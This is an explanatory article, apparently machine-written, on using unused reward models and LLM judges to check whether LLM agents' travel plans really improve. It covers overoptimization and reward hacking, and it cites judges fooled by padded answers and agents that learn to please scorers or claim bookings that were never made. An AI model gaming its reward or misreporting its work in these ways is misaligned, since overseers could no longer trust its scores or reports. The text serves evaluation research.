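# Reward models trained on human preferences as held-out evaluators of LLM agent plans

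## Reward models, LLM judges and agent plans

A reward model is a neural network that takes a request and a response and returns one number. The number is higher for responses that people would probably prefer, because developers train the network on records of people choosing between two responses. Developers usually use reward models to train large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chat assistants. They have the LLM write responses, score them with the reward model, and adjust the LLM so that high-scoring responses become more likely. A reward model can also score text from a system it did not help train, such as a plan written by an LLM agent, which searches, calls tools and makes bookings over many steps. If nobody used the reward model to build or tune the agent, it is called a held-out reward model, and its score provides a second assessment of the plan's quality.

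### From choices to a score

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each made up of two outputs for the same task and a label for the better one. For example, a person asks for a plan for a long weekend in Lisbon, gets itineraries a and b, and picks a. Neither itinerary comes with a score, so the model has to learn scores from the choices.

The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, makes the link. Write x for the request and r(x,a) for the score of itinerary a. The probability that a person prefers a to b is then

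P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If two itineraries have equal scores, the model predicts that 50% of people would choose each. Scores of 2.0 and 1.0 differ by 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73% would choose the first itinerary. A difference of 3 would raise that to about 95%.

Training works backwards from people's choices to the scores. For each pair, the developer computes the loss −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) and changes the network's weights to reduce the average loss. If people chose the itinerary that scored 2.0, the loss is 0.31. If they chose the one that scored 1.0, the loss is 1.31, and the correction to the gap between the scores is about 2.7 times as strong. *REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a test suite for reward models, writes the same loss as log(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen)) and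 describes the fit as maximum likelihood, which means the aim is to find the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every Lisbon itinerary changes neither the predicted choices nor the loss. A score therefore has no absolute meaning, and a Lisbon plan that scores 2.0 is not necessarily better than a Tokyo plan that scores 1.0. Comparing two agents on the same requests is safer because any offset specific to a request cancels.

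A reward model is usually an LLM modified to output a single number instead of text. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) added such an output to Qwen-3.5-9B, an open LLM, and trained it on 20,160 human choices between pairs of websites. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a much larger dataset, training eight public reward models on 26 million pairs labelled partly by people and partly by LLMs.

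### Scalar models, generative models and prompted judges

The network described so far is a scalar reward model. It takes one request and one response and outputs a number without an explanation. The term "reward model" on its own usually means this kind.

A generative reward model also learns from preference data, but it writes a critique before giving its judgment. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, tested several that compare two agent runs, write a critique, and then name the better run. Others critique a single response and then score it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, trained one that gives scores from 1 to 10. They note that a scalar model returns the same score each time it is run on the same text, while a generative model writes a different critique each time, so its users can add up the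 scores from many critiques to get a finer and steadier result.

An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to choose the better of two answers or to score a single answer. It needs no training specific to judging. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic study of the method in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, and also tried adding a reference solution to the prompt. The judge gives a verdict, usually with an explanation. Rewriting the prompt changes the judge's criteria, whereas a scalar reward model takes no instructions and applies the criteria implicit in the preference pairs it was trained on.

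### Position bias

When an evaluator compares two outputs, their order can change its verdict. Zheng and colleagues measured this by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, so that the two answers were close in quality, and asking three LLM judges to compare each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. Claude-v1 chose whichever answer came first 75% of the time. The test was hard, since even people could not always tell the answers apart, but a judge with no position bias would not favor one position so heavily.

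Those models date from 2023, and the problem has shrunk since. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) found in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* that LLM judges from 2026 hardly change their verdicts when the order of the answers is swapped, but that all eight typed decision models they tested did. Typed decision models are cheaper judges, most of them fine-tuned LLMs, that return a probability for each option instead of text.

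The standard remedy is to run every comparison in both orders. Zheng and colleagues counted a win only when the judge picked the same answer both times, and a tie otherwise. Wang and colleagues instead averaged the correctness of the two verdicts. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) points out that under this second rule, a verdict that flips with the order is right once and wrong once, so the pair earns half a point, the same as a coin toss would earn on average.

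The order of the answers can't affect a scalar reward model's score because the model computes r(x,a) without b in its input. This holds for the usual design, but *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (2024) describes a variant that takes both answers together and outputs one number for the pair, so order could matter there. LLM judges can also be sensitive to order when they score one answer at a time. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) found that LLMs scoring against a rubric tend to pick score options at particular positions in the list, and that reordering the criteria also changes the scores. Scalar reward models still share with LLM judges a bias towards longer responses, as Lukassen and colleagues note from earlier work.

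### Plans, trajectories and outcomes

Suppose a couple ask an agent to arrange four days in Lisbon for under €1,200. The plan is what the agent proposes to do, such as flying on Thursday evening, staying in Alfama and taking the train to Sintra on Saturday. The trajectory is the full record of the run, including every message, the flight searches and the prices they returned, the payment that failed and the second attempt. The outcome is whether a seat and a room are now booked in the couple's names. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses a similar example to distinguish the trajectory from the outcome. An agent may end its run by saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation is in the database.

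The errors an evaluator can catch depend on which of these it gets. If the agent made up a hotel price, the itinerary alone will look fine, but the trajectory will show that no tool returned that price. Wang and colleagues gave this kind of fabrication the lowest mark in the rubric they used to label planning runs. The outcome can be bad for reasons that have little to do with the plan, such as a hotel that stops taking bookings an hour before the agent tries to reserve a room.

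A program can often test outcomes automatically, by querying the database or running unit tests on code. A script can also check parts of a plan, by adding up the prices or confirming that the museum opens on Mondays. But it can't determine whether the Sintra day is too rushed, or whether this couple would rather have had a cheaper hotel and a better dinner. Introducing their Skywork models, Liu and colleagues note more generally that simple rules often fail to capture complex human preferences. Anthropic warns that even experts may disagree about whether a research report's synthesis is comprehensive.

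Even when a written test exists, a good plan can fail it. Anthropic describes how its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy while working on a flight-booking problem from a public benchmark. Its solution served the user better than the expected one but counted as a failure.

So people fall back on evaluators that measure preference, which is slightly different from correctness. Chi and colleagues separate the two for this reason. Software that meets every requirement can be unpleasant to use, and it can also look better than its rival when it is broken. Similarly, an itinerary that most people would choose may include a train that does not run.

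### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of an evaluator is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs on which it picks the labelled winner. Guessing gives 50% on pairs, but this baseline changes with the test format. In the main test of Malik and colleagues, the evaluator must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing gives 25%.

Raw agreement can flatter an evaluator when one answer is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement p_o and the agreement p_e that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each label, and computes

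κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Say an evaluator and a person each compare an old agent's plan with a new agent's plan on 100 tasks:

| | Person picks new | Person picks old | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator picks new | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Evaluator picks old | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The evaluator and the person agree on 70 of the 100 tasks, so p_o is 0.70. By chance they would both pick the new plan 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the time and both pick the old one 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of the time, so p_e is 0.50 and κ is 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40. If each instead picked the new plan on 80 tasks and they still agreed on 70, chance agreement would be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and κ would drop to about 0.06. Their shared tendency to pick the new plan would then account for nearly all of their agreement.

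*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared LLM judges with the majority vote of three experts on research plans. GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini-2.5-Pro agreed with the experts at similar rates, 75.3% and 73.9%, but their kappas were 0.44 and 0.27. By the kappa formula, chance alone would have given about 56% agreement for GPT-5-Thinking and 64% for Gemini-2.5-Pro.

When the evaluator scores many plans and people rank the same plans, rank correlation is the natural measure of agreement. The two common versions, Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho, both run from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (same order). Kendall's tau is the share of plan pairs that the two rankings order alike minus the share they order differently, so it is pairwise accuracy on a different scale. Without ties, 80% accuracy gives a tau of 0.6. Spearman's rho for n plans without ties is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where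 d is the difference between a plan's two ranks. Because the differences are squared, one large error lowers rho more than several small ones. For example, if the evaluator ranks five itineraries and swaps the top two and the bottom two, rho is 0.8 and tau is 0.6. If it instead puts the people's favourite last and leaves the rest in order, rho is 0 and tau is 0.2.

All of these numbers should be compared with how well people agree with each other, since no evaluator can match labels that contradict one another. This limit is the human agreement ceiling. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, an LLM judge agreed with human raters on 86.7% of labels (κ = 0.71), nearly as often as the raters agreed with each other (88.9%, κ = 0.76). The ceiling also varies with the material. When Wang and colleagues had two people independently choose the better agent run,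 kappa was 0.86 for runs about refusing unsafe requests and 0.71 for complex planning, the lowest of their four categories.

An evaluator can nevertheless agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, excluding ties, while the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. This can happen because both people's idiosyncrasies reduce their agreement, while an evaluator that always picked the majority's favourite would add none of its own. If people vote independently and agree 81% of the time, such an evaluator would match a single person's vote between 81% and 89% of the time. The low end applies if all the disagreement comes from a few toss-up pairs, and the high end if it is spread evenly across all pairs. Agreement between two people is therefore a rough, and probably slightly low, estimate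 of the highest agreement an evaluator can reach.

### The problem with a rising score

Every score from a reward model or an LLM judge is part quality and part error, and training an agent on the score rewards both. Zheng and colleagues showed how easily the error can be exploited. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding any information, and put the reworded copy in front of the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each judged the padded answer better in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 8.7%. An agent trained on scores from either of the weaker judges could raise its score by repeating itself, whether or not its planning improved. Past some point in training, the score can keep rising while the plans stall or get worse, which researchers call overoptimization. The training reward alone doesn't show whether an agent has learned to plan or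 to pad its answers.

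## How an unused reward model checks agent plans

Training can inflate the score it optimises, so the natural check is a second score that was not used in training. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) applies this check to a system that retrieves documents and writes answers from them. A rubric supplied the reward, so the rubric score was bound to rise whether the answers improved or the system only learned the rubric's quirks. The researchers therefore re-scored the answers with two LLM judges from different model families, neither of which used the rubric. The judges' scores ranked the training methods in the same order as the retrieval measurements had. A held-out reward model can check an agent's plans in the same way, and scoring thousands of plans takes little compute because the model returns one number per plan.

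### The procedure

Suppose a developer trains a trip-planning agent on scores from an LLM judge and wants to know whether the new version plans better than the old one.

1. The developer picks the reward model before training starts and records the choice. Many public reward models exist, and someone who tries ten of them afterwards will probably find one that favours the new agent.
2. The reward model stays out of every decision that shapes the agent. Its scores can't serve as the reward. Nor can they pick the best of n sampled plans, decide which checkpoint (a saved copy of the network from some point in training) to keep, or guide changes to the agent's prompt.
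3. Both agents plan the same tasks, which neither has trained on, with the same tools and settings.
4. A script writes every plan out as text in one fixed layout.
5. The reward model scores each plan together with its request. The new agent wins a task if its plan scores higher, and a tie counts as half a win.
6. The developer reports the share of tasks won, with a confidence interval.

Step 2 is easy to get wrong, because a score can influence a system without anyone training on it. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, use a reward model to steer an LLM's word choices while it writes. They chose the steering strength that worked best before reward hacking began, which they define as the reward rising while the win rate judged by GPT-4 falls. GPT-4 also judged the final comparisons. They chose the strength for the existing method and reused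 it for their own, so the choice probably didn't favour theirs. But because GPT-4's judgments had helped set the strength, GPT-4 was no longer a held-out judge of whether the steering had gone too far.

The held-out reward model may also have influenced the agent through its base model. A developer who starts from a public LLM may not know which reward models its makers used to train it. This matters less when the old and new agents share a base model, since both start with the same exposure.

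Public reward models have mostly learned from chat requests and answers, so the text in step 4 should follow that format, with the user's request, including its dates and budget, followed by the itinerary. If the old agent's plans are in raw data and the new agent's are under tidy headings, the scores will partly measure formatting. Asking an LLM to rewrite both would risk a worse problem, because it might fix a gap in the schedule without anyone noticing.

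The developer must also decide whether to include tool results, which can reveal prices the agent invented but may make the text very long. The agent runs in *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang et al.) have between 2 and 64 turns, with a mean of 10.6. If a reward model has a short input limit, the software may cut off the end of a long run, and the score won't reflect what happened there.

### The win rate and its interval

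If the new agent's plan scores higher on 124 of 200 tasks, its win rate is 62%. The standard error is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 200), or about 3.4 percentage points, and 1.96 standard errors on either side give a 95% interval of about 55% to 69%. The interval excludes 50%, so the result is unlikely to be due to luck in the choice of tasks. Narrowing the interval to 3 points on either side would take about 1,000 tasks.

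The formula treats the 200 tasks (40 cities with five budgets each) as independent. But an agent that plans a Lisbon trip badly at €1,200 will probably plan it badly at €1,500 too, so the true interval is wider than the formula gives. A planning agent can also produce a different itinerary each time it runs, and averaging several runs per task removes some of that noise.

The interval doesn't account for the reward model's mistakes. Suppose it picks the plan that people prefer on 70% of these pairs. If it is wrong equally often whichever agent's plan people prefer, its mistakes move the win rate towards 50%, and the win rate according to people would be (0.62 − 0.30) / (0.70 − 0.30) = 80%. But if its mistakes favour the new agent, people might prefer each agent's plan equally often. This would happen if the reward model picked the new plan on 82% of the tasks where people prefer it and on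 42% of the tasks where people prefer the old one. Its accuracy would still be 70% and the win rate 62%.

A reward model's high pairwise accuracy on someone else's benchmark isn't enough to interpret a win rate between two agents. The win rate also depends on which agent the reward model's mistakes favor when it compares their plans. Training tends to make those mistakes favor the new agent whenever the scorer used in training makes the same ones.

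### Comparing scores within a task

The procedure compares plans only with other plans for the same request because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on differences between scores. Any constant C(x) that a reward model adds to all its scores for a request x cancels out of the loss.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. They prove that equivalent functions predict the same preferences. They also prove that equivalent functions lead to the same optimal LLM under the usual training objective, which is reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. A developer could therefore fit a reward model perfectly, train a good agent with it, and never have reason to notice that its Lisbon scores are eight points higher than its Tokyo scores.

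Suppose the old agent scores 6.0 on the Lisbon request and −2.0 on the Tokyo request, and the new agent scores 6.5 and −1.5. The new agent is ahead by 0.5 on both. If it times out on Lisbon and the developer averages whatever scores exist, the new agent gets −1.5 against the old agent's 2.0 and looks far worse, mostly because its Lisbon score is missing. When both agents complete the same tasks, the constant that each task adds to its scores cancels from the difference between the averages. The averages can mislead when plans are missing, or when a chart compares this month's average on one set of tasks with last month's on another.

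A win rate ignores the size of each win or loss. An agent that wins three tasks by 0.2 each and loses a fourth by 3.0 has a win rate of 75% and an average difference of −0.6. If the agent plans travel, the fourth plan may leave someone stranded at an airport, so it makes sense to report both figures.

The constants also cause problems when a developer uses several reward models. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that if each model has its own C(x), taking the minimum or median of their scores is meaningless. They added a small term to the loss that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. This gives the models a common zero point within each request, but it still doesn't make a Lisbon score comparable with a Tokyo score, because scores centred on zero for every request can't show that an agent is good at Lisbon and poor at Tokyo.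 If the models were trained without such a term, the developer can find the plan each one scores highest and combine the results.

The constant comes from training on pairs, so training on individually labelled responses may avoid it. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) took its labels from users' follow-up messages in real chats. An LLM rated the satisfaction each message expressed, from 1 for explicit rejection to 4 for explicit satisfaction, which produced 186,000 labelled responses. The reward model learned the probability that a response's label y exceeds each level, and its score is the expected level, 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3). A score of 3.2 is supposed to mean the same level of satisfaction for any request.

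To test this, Peng and colleagues took 948 responses to various requests and measured how reliably well-received responses outscored badly received ones. Their models clearly beat reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, but the test labels came from the same pipeline as the training labels, which gives their models an advantage. A more serious problem for comparing agents is that users are happier when they ask for something easy, so a score that predicts satisfaction will partly reflect how easy the request was. Even if such scores are fully comparable across tasks, an agent tested on weekend breaks will look better than one tested on six-country rail tours.

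*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) offers a different solution, which is to compare plans for different requests. The theory allows this, and if people compare a Lisbon plan with a Tokyo plan, their choices tie the two constants together. The paper shows that, when scores follow a normal distribution, such pairs differ more in quality on average, which makes the labels more reliable because larger differences are easier to judge. The mathematics seems right, but it's less clear that people can say whether one couple's four days in Lisbon are better than another family's week in Tokyo.

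Within a task, the gap between two reward model scores can also indicate how far to trust the comparison. On one benchmark of chat responses, the models trained by Peng and colleagues picked the right answer on 77% to 78% of pairs overall. On the roughly half of pairs where the scores differed by more than 0.2, accuracy was 87%. A developer could use human labels to find out what counts as a wide margin for plans, then report the win rate on wide-margin tasks separately.

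### What selection does to the held-out score

A simple model shows how much a held-out score can correct. Each of many possible plans for one task has a true quality U, which two scorers measure with error. Part of the error, S, is common to both scorers, such as a bias toward long itineraries, and each scorer also has its own error, E₁ or E₂. The training scorer gives U + S + E₁ and the held-out scorer gives U + S + E₂. In the model, U, S, E₁ and E₂ are independent and normal with mean zero. U has variance 1, and the others each have variance 0.5.

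Now sample 16 plans and keep the one that the training scorer rates highest. The training score has variance 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, so its standard deviation is about 1.41. The largest of 16 standard normal draws averages 1.77, so the winner's training score averages 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50. Any other quantity rises in proportion to its covariance with the training score. The covariance is 1.5 for the held-out score, which shares U and S, and 1 for true quality. Dividing each by the variance of 2 gives 75% and 50% of the rise. The same ratios hold for any number of plans:

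| Plans sampled | Training score of the winner | Held-out score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 1.09 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.87 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 2.66 | 1.77 |

With 16 plans, the training score overstates the gain in quality by 1.25. The held-out score removes half of this excess, which comes from E₁, the luck of plans that happened to suit the training scorer. The other half remains because it comes from S, the error both scorers share. Testing on more tasks doesn't remove it, because the average held-out score converges to 1.87 when the true gain is 1.25. The held-out score would be right on average if the scorers shared no error, and would reproduce the training score if they shared all of it.

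Eisenstein and colleagues observed the same pattern in real reward models. They trained five copies of a language model from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times into a reward model, all on the same preference data. When one reward model picked the best of n responses, it gave its pick the highest average score. Reward models built on the same copy scored the pick lower, and those built on other copies scored it lower still. So changing the random seed in the first stage of training is enough to give reward models some errors they don't share. The gap persisted in the larger models.

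The simple model's weakest assumption is that errors are normal. Under this assumption, selecting more aggressively always improves true quality, so the model can't produce overoptimization in the strict sense. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) describes a training run in which an LLM's rating rose from 1808 to 1972 under its own training scorer but fell from 803 to 502 under a reference scorer.

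However, even a rare feature that the training scorer overrates can make true quality decline. Suppose one plan in 100 has a feature, such as a reassuring closing paragraph, that adds 20 points to the training score but doesn't help the traveller. Among 16 plans there is usually no such plan, and the average gain in true quality is 1.07. Among 100 plans there is at least one 63% of the time, and such a plan always gets the highest training score, so the average gain falls to 0.77. If the reassurance doesn't affect the held-out score, that score also falls, from 1.60 to 1.16, and the check works. If the held-out scorer overrates reassurance too, its score rises from about 4.4 to 13.6 while the plans get worse.

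The independence assumption can also fail. Longer itineraries may be better up to a point, so a reward model's preference for length is partly correct and partly an error, and the balance shifts as the agent writes more. Training can also lead an agent to produce plans unlike any that people labelled. The variances change on such plans, so measurements from the old agent's plans may be a poor guide to the new agent's.

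### Degrees of being held out

Developers can't observe S directly, but they can ask what the two scorers have in common. In the extreme case, they are the same scorer, so nothing is held out. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) tracks an LLM's score on tasks kept out of training, using the same judge that supplied the reward. This score rose along with the training reward, which is evidence that what the LLM learned carries over to new tasks. But if the LLM had learned how to get high scores from this judge without doing the tasks better, that would carry over just as well. The paper acknowledges that it has no measurements against people or other judges.

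An unused reward model is a better check if it was trained on separate data. Eisenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bai and colleagues (2022) split a set of human preferences in two, trained a reward model on each half, and used one to train an LLM and the other to evaluate it. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the LLM moved away from its starting point. Eisenstein and colleagues think this gap understated the problem, because both reward models were built on base models with the same pretraining data.

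Their own evaluator had the opposite weakness because it learned from the same preference data as the reward models used in training, although it was larger and had a different base model. They worried that its errors would correlate with those of the reward models, so they added PaLM-2-Large, an LLM judge that had never been exposed to that data.

Two reward models should share less error if they differ in both training data and base model. Wang, Lin and colleagues used such models in a robustness test, with one public reward model steering the LLM and another scoring the result. Their method beat the unmodified one in all three combinations, by 0.31 when UltraRM steered and Skywork-Llama scored, but by only 0.06 when Skywork-Qwen steered and UltraRM scored. They attribute the difference to preference mismatch, since the reward models disagreed on 31.0% of response pairs in the first combination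 and 40.3% in the second.

This is plausible, but the comparison is weak because the two leads come from different steering methods and from different scorers, whose points may not be the same size. It's also unclear which result should worry a developer more. A lead might shrink under a less similar scorer because the more similar one was passing on shared error, or because the less similar one measures something other than what the users wanted.

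If raters in two preference datasets chose the longer or more confident answer without checking it, reward models trained on those datasets will both have learned to favor such answers, even if the models come from different companies and have different base models. Asking people to compare the plans again wouldn't remove this error unless they checked more carefully than the original raters did, for example by looking up whether the train in a travel plan runs.

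### When an LLM judge gives a second verdict

Developers often run an LLM judge alongside the held-out reward model. Each can rate the new agent's plans better or worse than the old agent's, so there are four possible outcomes.

If both the training reward model and the unused one rate the new plans higher than the old ones, the improvement isn't confined to the training reward. This justifies a human comparison, or a limited release if little is at stake, but it doesn't establish that people will prefer the new plans. The most familiar error the two models might share is favoring longer plans. A quick test is to look only at tasks where the old and new plans are about the same length and check whether the new plans still score higher.

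If both rate them worse even though the training reward went up, overoptimization is the likeliest explanation, and the developer should keep the old agent while finding out what changed. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (Han, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in an image generator trained to render legible text. Under one training method and at one sampling setting, its text score rose from 0.59 to 0.70, while GenEval, which tests whether an image matches its prompt, fell from 0.63 to 0.46, and the preference score HPSv3 fell from 8.68 to 6.83. The text probably had become more legible, so the training reward was accurate for what it measured. An agent trained to stay within budget could likewise get better at that while its plans become less attractive, and the developer would have to decide whether to accept the trade-off.

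The mixed outcomes don't support a claim in either direction. If the reward model rates the new plans better and the judge rates them worse, the reward model may be rewarding polish. The judge may be penalizing invented prices, if its prompt includes the tool results. Wang, Lin and colleagues saw a similar split when they steered an LLM too hard. The reward model's score kept rising, but GPT-4 rated the output as good as or better than the unsteered LLM's in fewer than 40% of comparisons. GPT-4's verdict deserved more weight there because the reward model was doing the steering. A held-out reward model has no influence on the plans, so neither evaluator deserves more weight by default, and people should compare the plans on the tasks where the evaluators disagree.

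The reverse split, where the judge rates the new plans favourably and the reward model rates them unfavourably, is more suspicious if the training reward also came from an LLM judge. An agent that had learned to get high scores from LLM judges would produce this result. The split can also have an innocent explanation, such as the new plans meeting a request for step-free access that the judge's prompt mentions and the reward model gives little weight. Reading twenty of the plans should usually be enough to tell which explanation is right.

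A judge may give two plans the same score only because both reached the top of its scale. In *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026), a prompted LLM judge scored a planning model's reasoning during training and gave the maximum to 573 of 600 samples. Two agents scored this way would tie on nearly every task, however much their plans differed. Asking the judge to choose between two plans avoids this problem.

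Agreement between the two evaluators is often weaker evidence than it seems, because they can make the same errors. Suppose each correctly judges whether a new agent is better 75% of the time, and that better and worse are equally likely beforehand. If their errors are independent, both are right 56.25% of the time and both are wrong 6.25% of the time, so when they agree, they are right 90% of the time. But if both are wrong 15% of the time, both are right 65% of the time, and they are right in only 81% of the cases where they agree. If they always err together, their agreement is right 75% of the time, the same as one evaluator alone.

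Adding more evaluators has the same limit. In the U + S + E example, one score has a correlation of 0.71 with true quality. Averaging the scores of a huge number of scorers that all share S raises the correlation only to 0.82.

A low score from the held-out evaluator is generally more informative than a high one. Training pushes the new agent towards plans that raise its training score, including plans that the training score wrongly favours. If the held-out evaluator has the same errors, it will overrate those plans too. Training doesn't similarly push the agent towards plans that the evaluator wrongly scores low, although an unusual format might have that effect.

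### Wear through repeated use

A reward model becomes less held-out each time a developer changes the training recipe in response to its scores. Even if nobody trains on the scores, developers end up keeping the recipes that score well. *Rubric-Grounded RL* suggests choosing checkpoints by their score on held-out tasks, which is common and sensible. But the chosen checkpoint's score on those tasks will be too high on average, because a checkpoint can score best partly through luck.

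Picking the checkpoint with the highest win rate can make it look better than it is. Suppose a developer tests 20 checkpoints against the old agent, on 200 tasks each, and none is actually better. Each win rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points around 50%. If the results are independent, the highest of the 20 win rates will average nearly 57%, which is about where the 95% interval for a single test begins to exclude 50%. Running the chosen checkpoint on 200 fresh tasks would bring its win rate back towards 50%.

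Fresh tasks don't help if the agent has learned the reward model's own quirks. If the developer in the 16-plan example instead keeps the plan with the highest average of the training and held-out scores, true quality rises by 1.33, compared with 1.25 before. But the held-out score rises by 2.34, up from 1.87, and overstates the gain by 1.00 rather than 0.62, because the developer is now also selecting for the held-out model's own errors.

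Using the second reward model in this way can be a good decision if the developer then finds another one for the check. A third reward model with the same shared error and fresh private error would show a rise of 2.00. To have one available, a developer can set aside two reward models at the start, use the first during development while counting each use, and run the second only once, on the agent intended for release.

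## Training experiments with a reference scorer

True quality was known in the 16-plan example because the numbers were invented, but a developer with a real agent has only the scores. Measuring true quality throughout training would take many human comparisons, so researchers who study overoptimization usually use a model in place of people. They choose a strong scorer as the reference, have it label pairs of responses, and train smaller scorers on the labels. Then they train an LLM to get high scores from one of the smaller scorers, and use the reference to track whether its responses improve.

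This resembles the check with a held-out reward model, but the training scorer was trained on the reference scorer's labels. These two scorers therefore probably share more error than reward models trained on separate human data would.

### The original experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced the design that later experiments followed, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their reference scorer was a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels, then used each one to improve an LLM, either by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, which changes the LLM's weights.

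They used the KL divergence to measure how far this had moved the LLM from its starting point. It is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over responses y from the optimised model, where π(y) and π₀(y) are the probabilities that the optimised and original models give y. A KL of 0 means nothing has changed. A KL of 4 means a typical response is about 55 (e⁴) times as probable as it was before. Best-of-n has a KL of log n − (n − 1)/n.

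Gao and colleagues defined d as the square root of the KL divergence and found that two simple curves fit the reference score, measured from its starting value:

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

For best-of-n, α determines how steeply the score climbs at first and β how soon it turns down. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the score peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, which takes about 147 samples:

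| Samples (n) | d | Gain in reference score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Going from 147 samples to 60,000 would take about 400 times as many samples and lose a third of the gain. With the same α and β, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), or about 20. In practice each method has its own coefficients, so this doesn't mean that reinforcement learning is ten times safer. It uses far more KL than best-of-n for a similar improvement, and Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare the two methods.

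Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, and it also fit the results when they later ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more data both gave better reference scores, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. The size of the LLM made surprisingly little difference, with a 6-billion-parameter LLM peaking at almost the same KL as one with 1.2 billion.

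Independent, normally distributed errors would slow the reference score's rise but not make it fall, as in the U + S + E example, and Gao and colleagues derive the same result. They attribute most of the fall to responses unlike any the reward model learned from, such as answers so long that extra length no longer helps. They thought their LLMs were too weak to actively manipulate a scorer, and cautioned that the curves might no longer hold once LLMs could.

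### Ensembles and more data

One remedy is to train on several reward models at once. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They scored each response by the lowest of the five scores, or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Both methods give little reward to a response that only one model overrates. In some experiments, they also flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

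With best-of-n, neither rule led to overoptimization up to 12,500 samples. A plain average did when the labels were noisy, because one badly mistaken model can raise the average. Reinforcement learning also needed a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, to prevent overoptimization. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which substantially reduced performance.

An ensemble can't penalize an error that all its members make. The five reward models in Coste and colleagues' ensemble started from the same pretrained network, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that such models share more errors than models that start from different networks. All five were also used to train the LLM, so none can serve as a held-out check.

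The other obvious remedy is more preference data, and it has steeply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that, in a simplified model of training, the gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the spread of true reward among responses, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. The data term comes from a counting argument. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of N normal draws exceeds the average by only about σ√(2 log N).

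They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reference reward model, which labelled up to 300,000 pairs, and smaller reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Gains proportional to the square root of min{log M, K} fitted the results with an R² of 97% to 99%. Raising M from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 increases √(log M) by only about 25%. In this theoretical model, once K passes log(1 + 2pM), optimising harder can't raise the limit on the true gain, even if the training reward keeps climbing. A developer who can't get much more data should stop optimising earlier, and a held-out score can help show when.

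### Ratings that move in opposite directions

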